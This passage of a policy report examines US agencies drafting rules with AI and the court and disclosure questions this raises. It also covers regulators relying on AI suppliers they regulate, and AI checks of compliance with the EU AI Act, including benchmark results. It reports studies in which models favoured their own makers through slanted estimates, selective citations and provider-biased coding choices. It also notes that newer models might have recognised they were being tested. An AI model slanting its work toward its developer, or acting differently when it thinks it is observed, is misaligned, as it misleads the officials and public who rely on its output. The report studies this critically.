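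This is convincing for the invented study and the missing reply, but it leaves Dooling's point about the favour to the manufacturer largely unanswered, because the court would not look into it. The remaining disagreement is about whether the law requires officials to think or only to publish good reasons. Ascher and Lewis believe it requires thinking, since the Act lets agencies issue rules only after "consideration" of what the public has submitted. If they are right, an agency could break the law by publishing a polished preamble that no official had thought about, with little risk of losing in court.

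Jones and Ünel add that agencies already fall short of the ideal, since they largely settle their rules before they take comments, then write their replies to survive lawsuits. A contributor to Notice & Comment answers that even officials who have made up their minds may change them while writing a defence, and that an AI first draft may remove that chance.

The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason to treat models more strictly than people. Officials can hide their real motives too, but courts settle for checking their procedures because government needs human officials, whereas agencies can do without AI. Officials also swear an oath, and whistleblower and public records laws discourage them from misrepresenting what they did. But those safeguards still cover officials who use a model, so the argument is strongest where nobody at the agency took much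 part in the decision.

The essay also warns that a model trained on racist posts could bring race into a decision where the law forbids it. This is a serious worry when a model ranks applicants for a benefit, but it is harder to see how such bias would affect a braking standard.

Defenders of AI drafting can point out that agencies already use contractors to help write rules. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Series on Contractors in Rulemaking* found that agencies use them for many rulemaking tasks, sometimes extensively, and Jones and Ünel note that agencies often hire them to read and summarise comments. If a contractor may summarise 20,000 comments, a ban on using software for the same job needs further justification.

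Contractors are a precedent, but they also create problems. Dooling and Potter warn in *Regulatory Body Shops* that contractors bring conflicts of interest that current law does not adequately address, and that they can weaken an agency's reasoning and make its rules legally vulnerable. They also recognise that some agencies hire contractors because they lack the staff to write rules. Hiring a contractor at least leaves a contract, invoices and people whom a lawyer might question, whereas an employee can paste in text from a chatbot and leave no record of it in the file.

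### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have struck down a federal rule because an agency drafted it with AI. The closest decision, from a federal court in New York on 7 May 2026, concerns grants. DOGE had used ChatGPT to find grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities that related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The government terminated more than 1,400 grants, according to Bloomberg (2026). A former DOGE employee testified that he had not defined DEI in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

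Judge Colleen McMahon ruled the cuts unlawful in a 143-page opinion. Techdirt (2026) reports that she found it arbitrary and capricious to rely on ChatGPT's explanations, which were about 120 characters long. The law firm Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* (2026) treats the decision as a lesson for any organisation that builds generative AI into its work.

The decision may be less useful than hoped to people who challenge rules. Sorting grants by an undefined term would be arbitrary even if a person did it without AI. The challengers in this case also had sworn testimony about the prompts, while someone who challenges a rule usually gets only the file the agency compiled.

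Several groups are using public-records law to learn more about agencies' use of AI. Student Defense (2025) sued the Education Department in part to learn who supplies its AI systems. Democracy Forward's *Administration is Violating Public’s Right to Know How AI is Being Used* announces a suit against HUD and the State Department over several uses of AI, including rewriting or repealing regulations. These suits may produce documents, but they cannot overturn a rule. In Law360's *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns*, attorneys complain that they struggle to learn why, how and when environmental agencies use AI.

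Former federal officials nevertheless warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI, as Lee reported in August 2026. Agencies must show their reasoning, but people generally cannot trace how an AI system reached its conclusions. The warning is a prediction, as the former officials have no series of court defeats to cite. The risk also depends on how an agency uses AI. A judge who can follow the agency's own reasons may not care how the model arrived at its draft. Jones and Ünel think AI use alone is unlikely to lead a judge to overturn a rule but could sway one who already doubts the agency's explanation.

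### What agencies must disclose now

The Advancing American AI Act of 2022 requires federal agencies to keep a public inventory of their current and planned uses of AI. The inventory describes uses across an agency rather than for each rule, and it may be incomplete, as HUD's omission of SweetREX suggests.

An executive order from Trump's first term directs agencies to disclose relevant information about their use of AI. The White House budget office's April 2025 memo, M-25-21, mentions public trust, but Skerry complains that it mainly pushes agencies to adopt AI quickly. Neither document requires a notice on each rule that AI helped to write.

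The 1946 Act may already require more disclosure. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher notes that courts have long read the Act to require agencies to disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal, including assumptions and data. He concedes that this requirement may not cover every use of AI. It would probably cover using a model to estimate how many crashes the new brakes would prevent, but probably not using one to shorten a paragraph.

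Britain requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. Like the American inventories, these records describe tools, so they don't show who wrote a particular document. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring disclosure for individual documents. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A ministry could nearly always claim this exemption for a rule it drafted with AI.

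American states and towns have been more willing to use AI than to explain how they use it. A contributor to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* recommends Virginia as a model for federal agencies that want to modernise their rules with AI. Kingsland released its ChatGPT history only after a reporter asked for it.

### What a fuller record would contain

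The simplest proposal is a note in the docket, the public file for a rule. Ascher's organisation, Governing for Impact, tried to get one by commenting on a proposed rule from the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce. The group asked eleven questions, including whether the office had used AI, which product it chose, what prompts it entered, what output it received and how staff checked it. Ascher thinks an agency probably has to give at least a reasoned response to such a comment. The tactic is clever because, if an agency ignores the questions, a challenger can prove it from the docket.

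Jones and Ünel suggest that agencies also invite comments on their choice of model, the company responsible for it and their plans for managing its risks. An outsider might then point out, before the rule is final, that the comment-sorting tool loses technical objections.

Saved prompts and drafts might reveal the favour to the brake manufacturer, which a docket note would not. If the official chose the standard on Monday and asked the model for a safety case on Tuesday, the dates would help show that the choice came first. They would not prove bad faith, since an official can decide for good reasons and then ask for help explaining them.

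Saved prompts would also help the agency's own reviewers. Ascher's *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, which the Harvard Journal on Legislation published in April 2026, recommends that anyone reviewing a model's output also see the prompts, because a leading question can produce a misleadingly confident answer. Beyond treating the model like a junior employee, he suggests the following:

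- Ask the same question more than once, since a change in the answer can reveal uncertainty.
- Tell the model to raise objections before it reaches a conclusion.
- Add review by senior staff where the output directly affects what the rule requires.

Ascher offers these as good management and does not suggest that courts should enforce them.

An agency could also name an official who vouches that the published reasons are the ones it acted on. A court would then have someone to question if the account turned out to be false. Dooling would doubt the value of a signature alone, since she complains that a "human in the loop" often ends up merely checking the output. DOGE also promised human review, at half an hour per document. The statement would be more useful if the official had to explain which options they rejected and why, although a model could draft that explanation too.

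Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, propose that courts review AI use more closely where Congress left the agency broad value judgements, where the model did substantive drafting or analysis, or where rights or safety are at stake. Agencies could use the same factors to decide how much to disclose. An agency would need to disclose the prompts and drafts and name an official for a brake standard drafted by a model, but might need only a line in the docket for the correction of an out-of-date address.

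### Objections to disclosure

Agencies could reasonably object that "using AI" covers too much. Word processors suggest sentences and search engines write summaries, so a duty to report every use would put the same boilerplate on every rule. It would also add to the procedure that Caputo blames for making government less effective. A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems if it covered only models that proposed options, estimated effects, summarised comments or drafted reasons.

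Privilege is a harder problem. Agencies can usually withhold internal drafts and advice so that staff can speak candidly, and asking a model to find the weakest points in a proposal is much like asking a colleague. If opponents could read that exchange, agency lawyers might stop asking, and the agency would lose one of the better uses of AI. But HUD has released its instructions for SweetREX, so secrecy is not always necessary. When it is, the agency could save the prompts and show them privately to a judge if a challenger raised a serious doubt.

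The Regulatory Review notes that commercial licences often keep a model's design and training data confidential, so agency staff may be unable to say what the model learned from.

Disclosures are also difficult to check. An agency that falsely denies using AI runs little risk if nobody can detect AI use from the text. A model's explanation of its answer isn't conclusive, because it may not match how the model produced the answer. Entering an old prompt again may give a different result, and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Automatic logs would be better evidence than anyone's memory, but they would miss an employee's use of a personal account.

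Agencies currently have an incentive not to disclose their use of AI, because disclosure gives a suspicious judge one more reason to rule against them, and if they say nothing they will probably never be asked. Congress could change this by requiring disclosure and letting challengers see an agency's internal files if it conceals a substantial use of AI.

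## When a regulator's AI supplier is a company it regulates

A regulator that drafts a safety standard with a model from a company that must obey it has a conflict of interest to explain, even if the draft is sound. A rival that loses business under the standard will ask how much influence the supplier had. By then, the regulator may rely on the supplier for its daily work, keep its drafts on the supplier's computers, and have no replacement ready if the relationship ends. A better model would not remove the conflict or the dependence. Auditors would say the regulator lacks independence in appearance.

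### Gemini and the robotaxis

The US Transportation Department is the clearest example. It plans to use Google's Gemini model to draft rules. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The department regulates self-driving cars through its road-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

In *Driving the future of government*, Kelly (2025) announced for Google that more than 50,000 US Department of Transportation employees, including those at NHTSA, would move to Google's office software with Gemini built in. About 12,000 had it in December 2025, and the rest were to follow in 2026. According to ProPublica, the department's general counsel called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules".

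The US Department of Transportation is also writing rules that matter to Waymo. In a September 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*, it promised the first safety standards for how competently automated vehicles drive. Officials will have to choose which driving skills to test and how to measure them. They want the new requirements to address mishaps on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Hawkins (2026) reported in *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis* that the department has also proposed letting driverless cars do without a brake pedal.

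Nobody has shown publicly that staff used Gemini on any of these rules, that Gemini slanted a draft, or that Google asked for anything. A lenient rule would not be evidence of a slant, because the department openly wants to cut red tape for the industry. A slanted rule might also be strict. Waymo's cars carry laser sensors as well as cameras, while Tesla's rely mainly on cameras, so a demanding test of whether a car can detect a pedestrian on an unlit road might save lives and also cost Tesla more than it costs Waymo. If Gemini proposed that test, an official could not tell from the draft alone whether Gemini would have proposed it if Waymo had a different owner.

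Kingsland's data-centre ordinance raises a milder version of the problem, since ChatGPT wrote most of it and OpenAI depends on data centres.

A supplier could influence a rule, deliberately or not, in four ways. The model's output might favour the supplier, a very cheap contract might leave the agency dependent, the supplier might see confidential drafts, or the agency might lose access to the tool in a dispute. The evidence for these varies widely.

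### Whether models favour their makers

Some models favour the company that made them. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) gave 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies to 21 of those companies' models. They asked about the stories using 25 question templates, and used models to grade how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. A score of 1 would mean that a company's models gave the most favourable answers possible about their own company and the least favourable possible about the others. xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Google's scored −0.01, too close to zero to count as a bias in either direction.

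One of the questions was whether a story gave a reason to regulate the company more. DeepSeek's model got this question with an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. The model answered no, and added that OpenAI faced lawsuits over copyrighted material. Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable to DeepSeek. But the model's argument is respectable, and an official who saw only that answer would have little reason to suspect a bias.

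For the four companies whose models showed a bias, the newest models showed the least bias. That could be progress, or the newer models may have recognised that they were being tested.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked AI models questions that differed only in the company named. In one experiment, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude Opus 4.7 put the chance 6.5 percentage points lower, on average, when the company was Anthropic. OpenAI's models showed no such difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 1.2 points higher when the company was Google.

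Another of their experiments is closer to writing a preamble. The user had an interesting job and a better-paid but duller offer, and asked for research on how much interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job, which makes the duller offer look better. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Someone checking the citation would find a real paper and might not ask why it was cited. Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest in more than half of its answers when Anthropic made the offer. The other models almost never did, though OpenAI's had no bias to disclose.

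Betley and colleagues developed most of their tests on Claude, so the results may make Claude look worse than its rivals. Google's models still did well in conversation in both studies.

Their record in programming is worse. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, set 20 tasks that a programmer could complete with comparable services from several cloud companies. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than models from three companies with no stake in the choice. When it worked as an agent, building a ten-file project step by step, the gap grew to 39.2 points. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided Google's services in single answers but favoured them by 16.3 points as an agent. Catal and colleagues warn that these results aren't evidence of intent. Gemini may have been trained on a lot of Google's manuals.

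No published experiment appears to have asked models to draft a rule that binds their own maker. The programming tests may come closest, because a model proposing safety tests also has to choose among several acceptable options. Familiarity could affect that choice too, whichever company supplies the model. If Waymo has published more safety research than its rivals, ChatGPT might also suggest tests that resemble Waymo's. The department therefore has no good reason to assume that Gemini is biased towards Waymo, but Gemini's fairness in conversation doesn't rule out bias in drafting.

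### Contracts for less than a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, negotiates AI prices for other agencies. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on 25 November 2026 ("SI" stands for super intelligence), includes these offers:

| Supplier and product | Price | Offer ends |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |
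| xAI, Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |
| Google, Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off usage charges | December 2028 |
| Anthropic, Claude Enterprise | 40% off usage charges | January 2029 |

Google's 47-cent price covers a whole agency. The Transportation Department may pay more because it gets Gemini as part of a larger package of office software. Google's announcement doesn't give a price for that package.

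GSA has openly treated these as introductory offers. When it announced the new OpenAI terms in September 2026, it said that agencies had wanted to try AI before committing to a long purchase, and it called paying by usage "the next logical step" now that AI was becoming part of regular operations. Anthropic also moved on from its introductory price. Robles (2026), in *Anthropic extends $1 per user OneGov deal by a month*, reported that the company briefly extended its $1 offer in September, and the 40% discount followed in October. According to Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), use of Claude at federal civilian agencies had by then grown about 20-fold in a year.

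Staff may use an AI tool more because they find it helpful, so growing use does not prove that an agency depends on the supplier. The new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements have no minimum spend. An agency with five suppliers on a price list can switch more easily than one with a single supplier. The Transportation Department would find it harder to leave Google, because its email, documents and meetings also run on Google's system.

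Caputo calls the general danger "vendor capture". Suppliers may make it costly to switch, and may resist audits by claiming trade secrets. The programming experiments suggest another way dependence could grow. When Gemini 2.5 Flash chose a Google service for the first file of a project, Google services also appeared about 90% of the time in later files that did not need them. An agency that uses Gemini to write its internal software could therefore become more dependent on Google without anyone deciding that it should.

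There is no public evidence that any of this has made the department more lenient with Waymo. But a regulator that would have to retrain 50,000 people to replace a supplier has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and outsiders can see that reason whether or not it affects a decision.

### Drafts on the supplier's computers

Waymo would benefit from knowing months before Tesla which driving tests NHTSA was considering, because it could adjust its cars and prepare its comments. NHTSA's drafts will sit in Google's document storage even if nobody uses Gemini, so this risk came with the office software. Earlier suppliers would have posed a similar risk for any rule that affected them.

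A regulator that uses a supplier's AI model may expose its prompts as well as its drafts to that supplier. An agency lawyer's questions to the model might reveal which parts of a draft she thinks a court would reject. A company planning to sue would find those questions more useful than the draft, which contains only what the agency has decided to propose.

No public evidence shows that Google has read the department's drafts or passed anything to Waymo. Kelly says the software has FedRAMP High authorisation, meaning it meets the government's strictest security requirements for unclassified data in the cloud. GSA's agreement with OpenAI also includes terms to protect government data. These are real protections, but a security certificate mainly covers access by outsiders. The department also needs to know which Google employees can open its files, and whether it would find out if one did.

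### When government and supplier fall out

Agencies have already lost access to a model because the government itself cut off the supply. In 2026, during a dispute over military uses of Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a presidential directive extended the ban across the government. Anthropic sued the Pentagon and seventeen other departments and agencies, including the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026).

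In August a federal judge found the government's actions against Anthropic "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). A week later a Pentagon official said the designation still stood, although the commerce secretary had just suggested that Anthropic and the president were "in tune" (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). By the end of October GSA was offering Claude to every level of government at a discount. In a separate dispute, the government restricted two of Anthropic's most powerful models, then lifted the restrictions after several weeks (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*).

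An agency that started drafting a rule with Claude early in the year could have lost access to the tool, and perhaps to its saved prompts, before it had answered the public comments, despite having no part in the dispute.

A supplier could also withdraw a model to put pressure on its regulator, though none is publicly known to have done so. The Anthropic dispute suggests that the government has at least as much power over its suppliers as they have over it. A company afraid of losing federal business might therefore train its model to please the officials in charge, which would make the model poor at criticizing their rules.

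### Is it any different from a word processor?

Officials have used Microsoft Word for decades to write rules about software companies, and few people worry that it biased the rules in Microsoft's favor. On this view, Gemini is another office tool. The official who signs the rule is responsible for it, whatever software produced the first draft, and the public can comment on anything that looks wrong.

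This is a good reply for much of the department's work. If a NHTSA engineer has chosen the tests and asks Gemini to shorten her explanation, she can compare the two versions in a few minutes, so it hardly matters that Google owns the tool.

The comparison with Word fails when the model chooses the content, for example by suggesting which driving skills to test, picking the studies that support a benefit estimate, or classifying a complaint about Waymo as "general opposition". An official can take responsibility only for choices she can notice, and the experiments suggest that she would not notice a bias of this kind. She would see one answer, which would probably look fine, while Finke and Casper needed thousands to measure the bias. They conclude that nobody could detect it through normal use.

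A supplier can also change a model's behaviour overnight with an update. Unlike an update to a word processor, this could change which evidence the software recommends.

### What auditors may buy from a client

Accounting firms have to deal with this whenever they audit a software company. Deloitte audits Microsoft, and its staff need spreadsheets like everyone else.

Under the SEC's independence rule, part of Regulation S-X, an accounting firm is not independent if it has a direct business relationship with an audit client, or a material indirect one. The rule exempts a firm buying from the client as a consumer in the ordinary course of business. Deloitte, which audits Microsoft, can therefore buy Excel, but it could not set up a joint venture with Microsoft to sell accounting software.

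The international ethics code takes a similar approach. Buying from an audit client, or licensing its technology, does not usually threaten a firm's independence if the purchase is in the normal course of business and at arm's length. A purchase that is large or unusual enough may create a self-interest threat, and the firm may have to reduce or cancel the purchase. The code separately requires accountants to decide whether a tool's output is fit for the purpose. They should consider whether anyone has tested the tool for that purpose and whether they can understand and explain it.

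Office software at a normal price would pass these tests easily. The 47-cent offer is harder to judge. Google makes it to every federal agency through an official purchasing programme, which looks like the ordinary course of business, but few companies would sell at that price to a customer at arm's length. An auditor who took a client's product almost free would also have to consider the code's ban on accepting gifts of more than trivial value from audit clients.

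The auditing rules mostly concern the commercial relationship, so they help less with how the tool is used. If Deloitte bought a Microsoft model at full price and had it decide which of Microsoft's transactions looked suspicious, the purchase might be ordinary, but no sensible investor would be happy with the audit. The code's fitness test is a better guide here, and a regulator could borrow it by asking what it wants the model to do before asking what the model costs.

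### What an agency can do

Using several suppliers is the easiest remedy, and Finke and Casper recommend it to journalists and researchers working on political topics. NHTSA could ask two models to propose driving tests and closely examine any test that only one of them suggests. It would need to choose the models carefully, because replacing Gemini with Grok would swap one conflict for another, since Elon Musk controls xAI and runs Tesla. Claude also has this problem, as Google and Amazon have both invested in Anthropic, and Amazon owns Zoox, another robotaxi company.

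NHTSA could also replace company names with letters before a model sorts the comments. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, AI agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents tended to prefer answers labelled as coming from their own company, and they stopped when the researchers told them to load only the questions and answers, without the names. Even with company names removed, a model might still recognise Waymo from a description of its cars.

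An open-weight model, which anyone can download, would let the agency work on its own computers. The supplier could not read the prompts, change the model halfway through drafting a rule or switch it off. But downloading a model does not remove a bias it acquired in training, and DeepSeek, whose models are open, had the second-highest score in Finke and Casper's study. The agency would also need people who can run the model. Caputo suggests that governments may even need to build their own AI for core functions, which would be expensive. Procurement rules may also be an obstacle. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's draft contract clause for AI, partly because it might exclude open-source systems.

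GSA issued the clause around the end of September, and Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, found suppliers relieved to have it but still worried about how it would work in practice. For a regulator, the most useful terms would be these:

- The supplier keeps a log of every employee who opens the agency's files, and the agency can inspect it.
- The model stays the same until the agency has finished the rule.
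- The agency may test the model for bias and publish the results.
- If the contract ends early, the agency keeps its prompts and drafts and has time to move.

Low prices make such terms harder to enforce, since an agency that pays 47 cents can't threaten to withhold much money.

For a few rules, the agency should keep the supplier's model out of the substantive work. Federal law already bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, so a NHTSA lawyer with a large holding in Alphabet could not normally work on a rule for Waymo. The department could treat Gemini the same way on rules for self-driving cars. It would also have to include rules that affect Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, which the Federal Aviation Administration regulates. The ban should cover proposing tests, choosing evidence, estimating effects and summarising comments, but it need not cover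 spelling and formatting. Because Gemini is built into the department's office software, someone would have to switch it off for the people writing the rule, who would still be using Google's software to write it.

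## Checking documents against a regulation with AI

Regulated companies can also use AI to check whether their documents show that they comply. Under the EU's AI Act, providers will assess most stand-alone high-risk systems themselves, so they will usually both choose the tool and decide whether the system complies. Models have become good at checking documents in this way. But a model that reads only a company's documents can assess only the system they describe, which may differ from the one the company sells.

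### How a check works

The Act requires human oversight of software that ranks job applicants. An assessor checking a company's file on such software first splits the article into requirements that a reader can mark as met or not met, such as that a recruiter can override a ranking, because "does this file show enough human oversight?" is too broad a question to answer dependably. Splitting also helps when a model does the marking. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports this from building a test of questions about the Act. The model judge agreed with the human author more closely when it had a short list of specific criteria than when it compared each answer with an ideal one.

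The assessor then collects evidence for each requirement. For the override, this could be the design documents, the recruiters' training material and a log showing that somebody has used it. The assessor also has to determine the company's legal role, since the Act gives different duties to companies that provide a system and companies that use one.

Mistakes at this stage make later steps unreliable. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) examined 12 public checkers, only two of which use AI. The researchers observed none that tested whether a user's answers were complete and consistent before reaching a legal conclusion. One checker treated all real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns police use in public places.

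Next, the model scores the document against each requirement, cites the passages it relied on and gives its reasons. A person reviews doubtful cases, such as those where evidence is missing or the model changes its answer when asked again. Asking again won't expose every mistake, since a lenient model may pass the same non-compliant document each time.

The person reading a compliance report needs to know what any doubt is about. Tao and colleagues recommend that the report give the current conclusion, the missing fact and how that fact would change the answer. In reports from eight questionnaire-based checkers, they found that an average of 65% of sentences contained a hedge such as "may". The reports often left it unclear whether the law was conditional or the checker just lacked a fact.

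Compliance experts told Marino and colleagues that real assessments often involve a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators. If a model reads the documents once and scores them, nobody asks the engineers to explain gaps, such as a log that stops in March.

### What a tool could save

The estimates of two and a half days and €7,500 per system date from 2021, three years before the Act became law. Estimates of the cost of complying with the whole Act are higher and vary widely. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a European Commission estimate that the Act would add 6 to 10% to investment in high-risk systems, including the cost of proving compliance. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites costs of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

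The same paper gives the often-quoted 17% of a project's cost as the cost of complying with the whole Act, whereas Marino and colleagues give it as the cost of the assessment alone. The paper's version is more plausible, because if the €7,500 assessment were 17% of a project's cost, the whole project would cost only about €44,000.

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) separates the cost of paperwork from the cost of changing a product. A tool that reads documents reduces only the first. A model might cut two and a half days of reading to an hour, but if it finds that recruiters can't override a ranking, engineers still have to build the override.

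### Waiting until compliance is cheap

Some legal scholars expect the savings to be large enough to change when governments should regulate. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, argues that AI will bring compliance costs so close to zero that most regulations will impose no burden. O'Keefe and Frazier expect more of the costs to remain. An AI agent can't guard a data centre, for example, or shorten a six-month waiting period set by law.

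O'Keefe and Frazier, who usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, propose an "automatability trigger", under which some duties would begin only once AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, an expensive model that would make it much easier or cheaper for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. Testing whether a model can do this now requires human experts, whom a small company may not be able to afford.

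Under O'Keefe and Frazier's sample clause, the law would take effect a month after the US commerce secretary finds that a suitable automated test exists. The test may wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models, miss at most 1% of dangerous ones, and cost at most $10,000 per model, though these numbers are placeholders. The clause would cap the cost for every company, while the usual thresholds, based on computing power or money, only spare the smaller ones. O'Keefe and Frazier also think it would encourage developers to build compliance tools, because they would know there would be a market for them.

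The obvious danger, which the paper acknowledges, is that the dangerous model arrives before the cheap test. The companies best able to build the test may also be the ones the law would bind, so they would have a reason not to hurry. The 1% limit would also be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the secretary would need to see it catch about 300 of them in a row, which is more than may ever exist.

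Paperwork duties suit a trigger better, because a regulator could collect several hundred files and have experts mark them.

### How closely models matched legal experts

Marino and colleagues did something like this on a small scale in AIReg-Bench. They had an OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, invent AI systems for eight high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and exam supervision, and then write 120 excerpts of technical documentation. Each excerpt dealt with one of five articles of the Act, which cover risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. They instructed the model to make a third of the excerpts compliant and to include subtle violations in the rest.

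A team of six law students, law graduates and lawyers then judged the excerpts, with three people scoring each one from 1 (a very low probability that the system complies) to 5 (a very high probability). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two people, one unusually strict and one unusually generous. Without their scores, alpha rises to 0.786.

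The benchmark uses the median of three experts' scores as the right answer. On one excerpt about credit scoring, the scores were 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 1 would have been four points off, even though one expert gave the same score.

Ten models then did the same task with almost the same instructions:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Bias | Same score as experts | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
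| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | +0.242 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | −0.150 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | +0.492 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | −0.108 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | −0.192 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
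| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | +0.258 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | +0.742 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Weighted kappa measures how much closer a model came to the experts than it would have by chance. For each excerpt, take the gap between the model's score and the median expert's and square it, so that a four-point miss counts sixteen times as much as a one-point miss. Then compare the total with the total you would expect if the model had handed out the same scores at random:

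kappa = 1 − (actual squared disagreement ÷ squared disagreement expected by chance)

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.863 means its squared disagreement was about 14% of what chance would have produced. The model's rating was within one point of the median expert's on 113 of the 120 excerpts.

Bias is the average difference between the model's score and the median expert's, with a positive number meaning the model was too lenient. For a compliance check, this can matter more than kappa, because a harsh mistake wastes some of a company's time, while a lenient one may let a violation through. When Gemini 2.5 Pro differed from the experts, it was usually stricter. o3 mini scored above the experts on more than half of the excerpts and below them on two.

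When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a lenient scorer, to be "harsh but fair", its bias fell from 0.458 to 0.125, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, and its average error grew. Bias can fall while error grows because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low when averaged. GPT-4o's ranking of the excerpts also moved further from the experts' ranking. Marking every excerpt down by the same amount would have roughly preserved the order, so the model probably marked down some of the wrong excerpts. A regulator with a lenient model might do better to keep the ordinary instructions and raise the pass mark.

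Gemini's 0.863 comes from comparing it with the experts' median, which smooths out individual quirks, while the experts' 0.651 comes from comparing them with one another. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that Gemini beat the lawyers. Marino and colleagues ran a fairer comparison on 60 excerpts, testing whether a model could replace one annotator and stay at least as close to the other two. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

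That is a strong result for models from 2025, but it depended on giving them the text of the articles. Without that text, GPT-4o's kappa dropped to 0.654.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Four of the ten models came from OpenAI, which also made the model that wrote the excerpts. They came second, fourth, eighth and last, so sharing a developer doesn't seem to have given them an advantage as a group. People set the scores that counted as correct, so the test isn't circular.

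A bigger problem is that AIReg-Bench tests whether a model can recognise a violation that a company has described honestly, and a provider whose software fails the Act may well leave the failure out. AIReg-Bench used gpt-4.1-mini to invent violations, with instructions not to produce any that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. This made the excerpts possible to mark, since an expert can't spot a lie about a system that doesn't exist.

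The excerpts were also tidier than a real file, since each dealt with a single article. Marino and colleagues want to test models on real documentation, but companies publish little or none of it, perhaps because it is confidential. They have asked anyone who has some to release it in anonymised form.

Virgolin and colleagues tested newer models differently, by putting 110 questions about the Act to three general-purpose systems and five assistants that companies and a university lab had built for such work. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion for that question. GPT-5.5, with software that fetched relevant passages of the law, gave fully correct answers to 89% of the questions. The two best specialist assistants scored 89% and 90% on this measure, and the worst scored 63%. The two best had higher overall scores than GPT-5.5, mainly because their answers were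 shorter and their references more precise.

The remaining mistakes could be expensive. In one question, a company wants to put a high-risk system to a new use that its lawyers say is not high-risk, and asks whether it must keep logs. The best assistant told it to keep them for at least six months, but the expected answer was that it didn't have to. The graders also use the law as it stood on 1 May 2026, so they would accept starting dates for high-risk systems that the July amendment has since changed.

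A compliance check requires both knowing the law and finding the relevant facts in the documents. An AI assistant can state the rule on human oversight correctly and still miss a sentence on page 140 where an engineer mentions that nobody has switched on the override.

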